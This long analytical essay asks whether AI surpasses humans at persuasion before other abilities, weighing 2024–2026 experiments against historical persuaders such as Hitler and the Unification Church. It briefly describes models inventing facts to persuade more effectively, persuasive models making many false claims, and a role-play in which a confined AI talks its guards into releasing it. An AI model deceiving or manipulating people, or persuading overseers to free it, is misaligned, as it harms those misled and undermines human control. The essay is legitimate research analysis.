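The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. Earlier work had suggested that conversations packed with information are better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act, so the researchers changed the AI's instructions, telling it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation that typically lasted 10 minutes, each target could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

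AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. Clark and Linch both quote a ratio of nearly three, which comes from the June version of the paper.

Targets also rated the AI above the canvassers on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan how they would give. The AI's instructions mentioned only one of the seven. It may have used the others without being told to, but people who enjoy a conversation also tend to rate everything about it more highly, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the AI persuaded them.

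This experiment answers the objection that AI can change only what people say, but it provides little evidence about larger gifts. The firm's real donors had given about £36.50 on average, while the targets were dividing a pound the researchers had just handed them. Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because the sums were so small. A canvasser's strengths may also matter more when the request is larger. It is harder to turn away a person at the door than to stop typing, and someone thinking of giving £20 a month may want to know who is asking.

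### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the targets to a follow-up survey. Those from the first two experiments had typically had their conversations about 10 months earlier, and those from the third about 5 months earlier. They rated the same proposals again.

In this analysis, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk greatly. AI's remaining lead over the humans was therefore at most about 2 points, unless the humans had ultimately moved people away from the position they were arguing for.

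About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave its targets another £1 and the same choice about donating it. Those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

The follow-up is less reliable than the main experiments because the researchers hadn't preregistered it, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. Some effect on donations may also have remained undetected. But these problems can't easily explain a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9.

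A shift of 2 points after most of a year is not negligible, given that it came from about 14 minutes of typing. Further conversations might also have sustained the effect. People who use a chatbot every day could encounter its arguments on an issue many times, but nobody in these experiments discussed the same issue with a persuader week after week. For a campaign that reaches voters shortly before polling day, the immediate effect might matter more than the lasting one.

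### How far the result reaches

The experiments establish only the persuasion half of the weak version of Altman's prediction. They put AI above the typical professional on Linch's scale at these tasks. They don't show that it exceeds the human peak, because the persuaders included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such people might do better.

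The targets were also unusual, because they had agreed to take part and were paid for it, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Stafford points out that outside a study, people can choose whether to give a persuader 14 minutes. Simon accepts that AI is persuasive "at least in an experimental setting", but he considers persuasion easy compared with getting people's attention. A persuader with only 20 seconds can't make 37 claims, so AI would lose the advantage that seems to have mattered most.

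The human persuaders were also talking to strangers. Much everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other, as when a doctor texts a patient or a friend recommends a candidate. Trust may matter more than the number of facts in those cases, so AI's lead over strangers doesn't show that it would be more persuasive than someone the person knows.

It matters less that the targets weren't told whether their partner was an AI. People who know they're talking to an AI may discount what it writes, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. They also cite evidence that face-to-face warmth may add little. In one study, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. In another, adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

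Some of the limits may have held AI back. The models were general-purpose products given written instructions, each target encountered them only once on a given issue within an experiment, and the research took so long that some of the models were old by the time the paper came out. Linch suspects that such experiments don't show everything a model can do, partly because ethical rules forbid researchers from trying the methods a dishonest persuader would use.

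## Did persuasion arrive earlier than other AI abilities?

Altman's prediction was about the order in which AI abilities arrive, so showing that AI is more persuasive than debaters and canvassers isn't enough to confirm it. Confirming it also requires knowing when AI passed each level of human skill at persuasion and what else it could do by then.

### From parity to a lead

Hackenburg and colleagues recount that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its models with human writers. People and models wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after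 reading an argument. Within each class of model, small and large, every new generation was more persuasive than the last. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, was slightly less persuasive than the human writers, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The writers weren't experts, but the most persuasive stood to win a bonus.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) describes tests against stronger opponents. Articles and chatbots produced by the model competed with articles by professional writers on political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. The AI was no more persuasive overall, though it came out ahead in three of twelve comparisons. In spoken conversation, it had only 65% of the effect that a human had. This is weak support for the idea that AI's lead should shrink when both sides have to speak, because the model had no overall lead in text either.

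OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of those replies and real users' replies. In the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 50, meaning its replies beat a randomly chosen human reply half the time. GPT-4o scored 78, and an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 82. The final version, from December, reported scores between 80 and 90. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95.

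These scores measure how persuasive a reply looked to an outsider, not whether it would have changed the mind of the person who wrote the post. Linch notes that GPT-4o did considerably better when researchers secretly tested it on the forum itself. People who post there also expect reasoned debate, which suits language models.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) searched for studies up to May 2025 and combined seven, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

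The results behind this average varied widely, with AI ahead in some studies and behind in others. About three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies. The choice of model, the topic, and whether AI held a conversation or wrote a single message together explained 82% of the variation between studies, though none of them explained it alone. But Hölbling and colleagues had only 12 results to fit, and they warn that their combined statistical model may be fitting noise. It estimates that the GPT-3 generation was more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation, which is hard to believe. The average is also weak evidence about the best AI of 2025, because five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

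About six months after that search, AI beat the coached debaters. The tests had changed as well as the models, which may partly explain why the improvement looks sudden. Most of the earlier results came from single written messages, while the debaters faced an AI that could talk for a quarter of an hour. Better models seem to help much less with single messages. In an experiment with 25,982 Americans, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found sharply diminishing returns to model size. The leading models already scored full marks on the basic task of writing a coherent message on the assigned side. Some of AI's apparent progress since 2024 may therefore come from researchers letting it argue at greater length.

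### Persuasion beside hacking, programming and mathematics

In August 2024, persuasion seemed well ahead of the other abilities in OpenAI's risk ratings. It was the only one of four risk areas in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above "low". The model solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

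However, OpenAI had set separate thresholds for each area, so "medium" for persuasion and "low" for hacking aren't on a common scale. Percentiles are no easier to compare. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that a model related to o1, with extra training in programming, ranked in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In the same month, an early version of o1 scored in the 82nd percentile on r/ChangeMyView. The Olympiad's contestants are among the best young programmers in the world, while anyone can reply to a post on Reddit, so beating about half of the contestants is arguably more impressive than beating four in five Reddit replies.

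AI then improved very quickly at mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

Whether persuasion arrived early depends on the level of skill. AI could write as persuasively as an ordinary person when it could still barely hack. It overtook expert debaters in late 2025, only months before it was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Beyond the level of the best humans, mathematics came first. AI has done things in mathematics that no human had managed, but nobody has shown that it persuades better than the most persuasive people.

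The weak version of Altman's prediction will come true if AI beats both debaters and canvassers in short text conversations at least a year before it outperforms experts at all other computer work. AI had beaten the debaters by about November 2025 and the canvassers by about April 2026, and as of December 2026 it still doesn't outperform experts at all of that other work. If that remains so in April 2027, the weak version will have come true. It may have come true already, since AI might have been able to beat canvassers before anyone tested it. The middle version, in which AI gets people to make real sacrifices, looks less likely than it did in 2023. Faster progress in AI's other abilities leaves less time for persuasion to reach that level first.

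It has become harder to date precisely when AI became persuasive relative to its other abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities OpenAI tracks most closely, while keeping cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company still studies persuasion, but its framework no longer rates new models on it as it does on hacking. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability substantially less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

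### Reasons to expect persuasion early

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including sermons, advertisements, court speeches and forum arguments, so they can pick up a great deal about persuasion without being trained specifically for it.

Companies then have people compare a model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. The answers people prefer probably overlap with the ones that convince them. OpenAI's tests provide weak evidence of this. In September 2024, people comparing short political messages found those from an early version of o1 more persuasive than GPT-4o's 54% of the time. By December, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o using more data about what users preferred, and it beat all the o1 models. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the preference data, so something else may have caused the improvement. Training on approval could even make a model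 less persuasive, if it learns to agree with people instead of changing their minds.

Chatbots are also normally used for conversation, so they can try to persuade people without extra tools, whereas hacking requires them to operate unfamiliar tools and complete many steps in the right order.

Mistakes probably matter less in persuasion, too. An argument can convince people even if it contains a made-up statistic, whereas one false step ruins a proof. Anthropic gave its models four instructions for writing arguments, and the one that allowed them to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments. This tolerance for mistakes could help explain why models that were too unreliable for long technical tasks could already argue as well as ordinary people.

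### Reasons to expect it late

AI models are trained on millions of arguments, but that training rarely includes testing an argument on a person and measuring whether it worked. Training on text may teach a model to predict what people will say without teaching it how to change what they think. Companies could search their chat records for users who say the chatbot convinced them, but people also say that to be polite or to end a conversation.

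A computer can check many proofs and programs in moments, so a model can practise mathematics and programming millions of times with no human involved. Feedback on persuasion is slower and much noisier. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its model is 1 point more persuasive than the old one, and individual people's shifts typically differ from the average by 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many conversations with each version:

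n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300

At 15 minutes each and $20 an hour, the two sets of conversations would cost about $63,000. A large company can afford that occasionally, but not for every small adjustment to a model. Training doesn't require a reliable result at every step, because errors average out over many conversations, but it does require a great many of them. Barnes's budget of $100 million would pay for them, so a determined developer could still train a model this way.

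Practising on other AI models would be far cheaper than practising on people, but it would help only if the models reacted as people do. Anthropic tried using models to judge persuasiveness and found that their scores didn't correlate well with people's. In an OpenAI test where one model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, a version of the small model o1-mini without the usual safety training succeeded 48% of the time, against 26% for GPT-4o itself. But when human evaluators scored arguments in OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test, GPT-4o got 78 and that version of o1-mini got 68. Tricking a model and writing a good argument are different skills, so practising one may not improve the other much.

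Evolution may also give us reason to expect AI to surpass humans later at persuasion than at mathematics. Our ancestors gained allies and mates by persuading each other but gained nothing by proving theorems, so human persuaders may set a much higher standard than human mathematicians do. The 2026 experiments suggest that this argument applies better to some kinds of persuasion than to others. Evolution prepared people to win over neighbours face to face, but did little to prepare them for typing facts about the pension age to a stranger. AI's lead in that task came largely from writing quickly and recalling a lot of information, which it can do without exceptional social skill.

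### Which stage of training makes a model more persuasive?

If practice is the obstacle, the kind of training matters. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small open model from Meta's Llama family in three stages. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing to write persuasively. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimisation, in which the model saw pairs of arguments for the same claim and learned to favour the one that had shifted a reader's view much further.

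The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions and rate their agreement before and after each text. One group read neutral texts, and everyone else read arguments tailored to their own profile.

| Text | Average shift, on the study's own scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy text | 0.103 |
| Llama after fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
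| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Imitating arguments increased the shift by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

That last stage is the closest to rewarding a model for changing minds, but its result doesn't show that such rewards fail, because the model had little new to learn from. Dalmiere and colleagues took the pairs from the same arguments they had already used for fine-tuning. Anthropic had also asked only three people to rate each argument, so some "winning" arguments may have won because their readers were easier to persuade. Training on millions of new conversations could give a different result.

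The study has other weaknesses. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, although it had persuaded people in earlier research, and the researchers couldn't explain the discrepancy. They hadn't preregistered the study, and they tested only single texts, not conversations.

The benefit of fine-tuning is more believable because it matches earlier research. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a study of 19 models in which extra training and better instructions increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. If that is right, the order in which abilities arrive depends partly on what developers train for, because someone could make a small model much more persuasive without making it better at mathematics or programming.

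## Do exceptional human persuaders show that a much better persuader is possible?

AI has beaten debaters and canvassers, none of whom had founded a religion or taken over a country. A few people in history have, and believers in superhuman persuasion often cite them as an existence proof (a real case showing that something is possible). They argue that if a man with no money or rank could talk his way to absolute power, an AI could do at least as much and probably more.

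### Is the record the limit?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that any AI could be a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the most extreme case anyone has seen is rarely the limit. Socrates might have thought that nothing could get colder than a winter night in Athens, at about 40°F. Physicists eventually used experiments and theory to find the lowest possible temperature, which is far below that. Alexander had seen no such evidence for a limit on manipulation.

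Alexander also thought Hubbard was the wrong person to treat as the human record, because people stop using the word "cult" once a leader is successful enough. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and went on to rule Germany, one level above Hubbard. He ranked Muhammad above Hitler, purely for his ability to create a movement. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his own family and ended his life as ruler of Arabia. Alexander said the level to worry about was the one above Muhammad. His 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* treated Hitler as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do.

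The temperature example shows that a record isn't necessarily a limit, but it doesn't show how far beyond the record anyone could go. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall. Someone could probably grow a little taller, but nobody expects anyone to reach five metres. To know whether persuasion is more like temperature or height, we would have to know what made the best human persuaders so persuasive.

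Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that AI could become much more persuasive than any human. He imagines an AI that can imitate the best human persuaders but lacks their human weaknesses. It would read every signal from its target correctly, have unlimited time to think, know far more than any person and never make a stupid or emotional mistake. It could also rehearse by trying many possible replies on a simulated person and looking several steps ahead, as a chess program does. Mowshowitz thinks the result would obviously be a "persuasion monster", though he admits that his attempts to convince doubters have failed. He thinks the only real question is when it would arrive compared with other AI abilities.

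His argument is better than an appeal to the record alone, but removing a weakness helps a persuader only as much as the weakness was holding them back. A canvasser who loses her temper at one door in 200 would gain very little by never losing it. But the coached debaters' slow typing could account for AI's whole lead over them in the 2026 experiments. Rehearsing on simulated people has the same drawback as training on them, since they may not react as real people do.

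The first step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. An AI could copy a famous speaker's words, timing and tone, but it would get the same results only if these had caused the speaker's success.

### Combining many persuaders

Another argument, made on a forum by a believer in superhuman persuasion, is that any given salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone. An AI that could imitate all of these persuaders, and choose the right one for each target, would therefore succeed with most people, even if no single method it used was better than the best human's.

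Suppose there are ten persuaders, each of whom can persuade 20% of the population. If each one's chance of persuading you is independent of whether the others can, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so together they could persuade about 89% of people. But if the same gullible 20% respond to all ten, together they could still persuade only 20%. The total could also fall in between, for example if half the population never responds to anyone and each persuader has a 40% chance with everybody else.

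| Who responds | One persuader | All ten combined |
|---|---|---|
| Each persuader works on an independent 20% | 20% | 89% |
| Half never respond, and the rest have a 40% chance with each persuader | 20% | 50% |
| The same 20% respond to everyone | 20% | 20% |

An AI can reach even the 89% only if it knows which persuader to imitate for each person. If it has one attempt per person and picks at random, it persuades 20%, the same as any one of the ten. It could try all ten in turn, but someone who has just rejected three different approaches in the same chat is likely to be suspicious of the fourth.

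So the argument depends heavily on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Research on hypnosis offers some evidence, because psychologists have long measured how strongly different people respond to it. According to *Ongoing Dynamics of Peak Alpha Frequency Characterize Hypnotic Induction*, responses to hypnotic suggestion vary widely between people, but adults tend to get similar scores when they retake a standard test. A review, *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine. A brief overview*, classes 10–25% of people as highly responsive and another 10–25% as least responsive. Most of the people tested were students, so the proportions may differ in the wider population.

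If responsiveness to hypnosis depends mainly on the person being hypnotised, ten hypnotists will succeed mostly with the same people, and combining them will gain little. But standard tests of responsiveness use roughly the same suggestions for everyone, so they can't show how much a more skilful hypnotist would add.

Hypnosis is also a poor model for persuading people against their will. *Hypnosis*, an overview of its use against cancer pain, quotes a definition of hypnosis as an agreement between hypnotist and client. That definition doesn't rule out hypnotising an unwilling person, but if the successes come from people who agreed to take part, they are little evidence about people who would refuse.

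### Recruitment to the Unification Church

The Unification Church is a better test of whether a group can win over people who didn't intend to join anything. Sun Myung Moon founded it in South Korea in 1954. By the 1970s his young Western followers, known as "Moonies", were giving up promising careers to sell flowers and hand out leaflets on city streets, and many married partners he had chosen for them. Parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their adult children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them from the church.

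*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, investigated this. She interviewed members for at least eight hours each and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them didn't join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts at about the same time got very similar results.

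The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book about the research, described the church's methods as those of every salesman, taken further. Members never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The review reported that 10% of workshop guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

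Other accounts give different figures for the first week. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of extracts from research on the subject, includes 8% from a later book by Barker and "fewer than 25%" from the economist Laurence Iannaccone. But in all the accounts, only about 4% or 5% were still full-time members after a year or two. Of the people who visited one of the church's centres in 1979, at most 1 in 1,000 was a member by the mid-1980s.

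The same collection shows that recruitment fell far short of the church's hopes. Steven Hassan, a former member who became a critic of cults, recalled that the church wanted each member to recruit one new person a month. If 150 members and all their recruits had managed that for a year, and nobody had left, the church would have had more than 600,000 members. Hassan recruited two people in his first three months. Barker counted fewer than 150 Moonies in Britain at a time when many people there believed the country had tens or even hundreds of thousands.

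These numbers are evidence against irresistible persuasion, but 4% isn't necessarily a low success rate. Critics of cults have compared it with the roughly 1% of the audience who came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and who then went home to their families and jobs. Giving up a career is a far greater change than moving 14 points on a rating scale. But the workshop guests had been curious enough to accept an invitation, so a thousand people chosen at random would have produced fewer converts.

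An AI with a large enough audience could gather many followers even if it persuaded only a small fraction of that audience. But that would be an ordinary cult on a large scale, and it wouldn't address nostalgebraist's doubt that a cult could attract people who dislike cults.

The church doesn't seem to have needed a rare talent for persuasion to win its few converts. Moon inspired the movement, but ordinary members, many of them recent converts, did much of the recruiting. They had a routine, a building and plenty of time. The appeal also depended on the audience. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, says the Western converts were disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle-class. The church offered them something they felt was missing from their lives, or could easily be led to feel was missing, and its religious teaching attracted many of them.

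This gives some support to the argument from combining persuaders. A movement that appealed mainly to idealistic graduates left plenty of people for other movements to attract. But most of the idealistic graduates who came to the workshops also said no, and nobody knows how many of them would have said yes to someone else.

Barker also explains why outsiders thought the church was so much bigger than it was. People counted new members more often than they counted those who left. The church wanted to look successful, while its opponents and the press wanted it to look dangerous, so almost everyone who talked about its powers of persuasion had a reason to exaggerate them. Stories about other great persuaders may be exaggerated for similar reasons.

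Groups with more control over their targets have not clearly done better. An article in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* reports that Chinese and Korean captors used torture and beatings as well as persuasion on prisoners during the Korean War, yet changed the basic beliefs of very few. But the prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors. The psychologist Margaret Singer thought affection worked better than force, and a chatbot that people like and consult every day would be closer to an affectionate persuader than to a captor.

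### Hitler's speeches

Hitler is the most useful of Alexander's examples because he rose in a modern state that held elections and published the results. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) used those results to estimate how many votes his speeches won.

Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925 and lifted the ban in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. His party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932. The party might have grown just as fast without his speeches, although many historians have inferred from the rise in votes that the speeches worked.

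Selb and Munzert compared places that Hitler had visited with places that he hadn't. He tended to choose large towns, where the Nazis were usually weaker, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. To correct for this, they estimated how likely he was to visit each area, based on facts such as its population, its previous vote and its distance from an airfield. They then matched each area within 10 kilometres of a speech with a similar one further away, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two. Suppose, for example, that the party's share of eligible voters rose from 15% to 32% in a town where Hitler spoke, and from 14% to 31% in its match. The party gained 17 points in both, so the speech appears to have added nothing.

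Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within 1 percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between the 1930 and July 1932 elections, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains, it did slightly worse in places where Hitler had spoken than in matched places where he had not. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no clear difference.

The one positive effect came in the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances. His speeches seem to have won some votes, but far too few to change the result. Selb and Munzert suggest that the speeches had an effect because there was so little time for it to fade. That would fit the 2026 experiments, in which most of AI's effect disappeared within months.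 However, when Selb and Munzert tested for fading directly by counting only the speeches closest to each election, the results were inconclusive.

The study compared places, so it can't show how individual listeners responded to the speeches. Some may have become devoted Nazis while alarmed opponents in the same town turned out to vote against Hitler, and the two effects would have cancelled out. A comparison between towns also can't detect an effect that newspapers spread evenly across the country. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was probably small, because the Nazis had little access to the mass media and their own national paper had few readers.

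The results also don't show whether the speeches brought in money or party members, or how Hitler affected people in small meetings. Some of Alexander's most striking evidence is about such effects, including reports from the party's early days that everyone who talked to Hitler started agreeing with him. He may therefore have been an exceptional speaker despite the study's results. But his speeches explain little of why the party's vote grew more in some places than in others, even though the election campaign was about as favourable to a great orator as any in modern history.

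Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak support for democracy, voters who had lost their ties to the older parties, and weak institutions. They also cite research on German radio. Before 1933 most political broadcasts favoured the government, and areas with better reception gave the Nazis less support. Soon after the Nazis took over the stations, areas with better reception gave them more support. Control of the stations seems to have mattered a great deal, and Hitler gained it through political office, after most of his rise.

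Alexander had anticipated the objection that circumstances explain Hitler's success, and replied that racism and discontent have existed everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler. But a rare result doesn't require a rare talent if it depends on several things happening together. For example, if a leader needs an economic collapse, divided opponents, a loyal organisation and allies who underestimate him, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance, all four will occur together in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

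### Skill, luck and starting again

Famous persuaders are also a biased sample, because we rarely hear of those who failed. Suppose 10,000 equally persuasive people each start a movement with 50 followers, and every year each movement has an even chance of doubling or collapsing. After ten years about ten movements will be left, each with more than 50,000 followers, and their leaders will seem exceptionally persuasive. Real leaders do differ in skill, and skill presumably improves their odds, but studying only the winners can't show how much of their success came from skill.

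One way to separate skill from luck is to see whether a person can succeed again somewhere else. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, observes that famous politicians typically rose to power only once or twice, and that there are no good examples of someone doing it repeatedly in different political environments. He thinks most of them succeeded because they were the right person at the right time. Grigori Rasputin fits this description. He had great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, who believed he could help their sick son, but not over the nobles who murdered him.

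The lack of repeat successes is weaker evidence than it first appears, because successful leaders, such as dictators, have little reason to give up their position and start again. Hubbard did start again, in a sense, when he founded Scientology after the organisation behind his first movement, Dianetics, went bankrupt. But he was offering similar ideas to a similar audience.

One reader replied to Gietelink Oldenziel with the example of Lyndon Johnson. Johnson's rise in the US Senate is a better example because he had already succeeded in student politics and among congressional staff, so his talent evidently carried over to new settings. But much of that talent lay in making deals, which requires something to trade as well as skill with words.

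Sales and fundraising are a cleaner test because the persuader starts again with each new customer or donor. Gietelink Oldenziel believes that, above a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right audience and making many attempts. The 2026 experiments also found no exceptional talent among their human persuaders, but 15 minutes of typing may not reveal the kind of talent that draws large crowds.

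The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has played a confined AI in text role-plays and reportedly persuaded some of the people playing his guards to let him out, but this is weak evidence because the transcripts are private.

The historical cases prove that some people gain enormous influence over others, and they reveal no limit that an AI couldn't pass. But they don't prove that a single skill was responsible, or that the same skill would work as well on a new audience. An AI that learned to speak exactly like a great leader would still lack the leader's organisation, allies and historical circumstances.

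## What does tireless, adaptive conversation add?

An AI can hold a separate conversation with each person and adapt its argument to what that person says, whereas an orator such as Hitler had to give everyone in the hall the same speech.

Suppose a campaign wants a 58-year-old roofer to accept a higher state pension age. Its leaflet explains that people are living longer and that pensions are expensive. He already knows that, and the leaflet doesn't address his objection, which is that his knees won't last. An AI persuader can ask what bothers him about the proposal, describe the support for people who have to stop work early, and check whether that settled the matter. If he replies that the benefits office turned his brother down, it can respond to that too, without losing patience if he keeps bringing it up.

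A good canvasser can do the same, but she gets tired, has other doors to knock on and may not know the rules on early retirement. The leaflet can't do it. If each voter has one of 20 main objections, all equally common, and the leaflet has room to answer four, it misses the main objection of 80% of its readers.

But one question is enough to learn the roofer's objection. After that, a single letter answering it might work as well as a long conversation. Many experiments don't separate the benefit of knowing someone's objection from the benefit of discussing it with them.

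### Conversation against a fixed message

The largest test is the 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to supply facts made them more persuasive. They recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

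Some participants instead read a 200-word message by one of the models. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, while a conversation with it moved them by 10.5, or 52% more. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than its message did, a 41% increase. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Conversations persuade people better than short messages do, but adaptation may not be the reason. Seven turns hold far more text than 200 words, so the people in conversations also saw more arguments. The researchers gave the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. "Deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views before it argues, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations stopped after ten turns, so listening may have left the model fewer turns for arguments.

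The 2026 experiments also suggest that AI is not unusually good at adapting to its target. When it wrote at human speed and length, it could still respond to everything the target wrote, but it was only as persuasive as the debaters.

### What made the models more persuasive

The 2025 study also compared other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|
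| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |

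The gain from computing power was clear among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, which companies train in different ways. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much (10^(3.5/1.59)) to gain 3.5 points from size alone.

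The most direct way for a persuader to adapt is to choose each reply by its predicted effect. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much a reply would move the person. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move the person most. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so an organisation wouldn't need a big company's equipment to build a persuader like this. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too alike to offer much choice.

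Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. Dalmiere and colleagues had found imitation more useful than learning from readers' preferences, but they had only a few ratings for each argument. The 56,283 conversations are probably a better guide to what a developer could achieve by rewarding a model for changing minds.

Knowing someone's objection may still be useful, even though giving the model information about the person added little. In one version the model received the person's own explanation of their view, but a model without that explanation could ask for it.

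More persuasive models were often less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. When they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version also made considerably more false claims than the less persuasive version from August 2024.

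The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. They also told a large Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. However, that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Making things up did seem to help in Anthropic's 2024 test.

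The researchers picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Answering a believer's own reasons

Much of the interest in tailored rebuttal comes from an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly shift. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers described a theory they found convincing and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

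In 2026 *Science*, which had published the experiment, warned readers of problems with it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and the published analysis applied the screening rules differently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The three researchers reported that their corrected results were similar to the originals in direction, size and statistical significance. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected results when it issued the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

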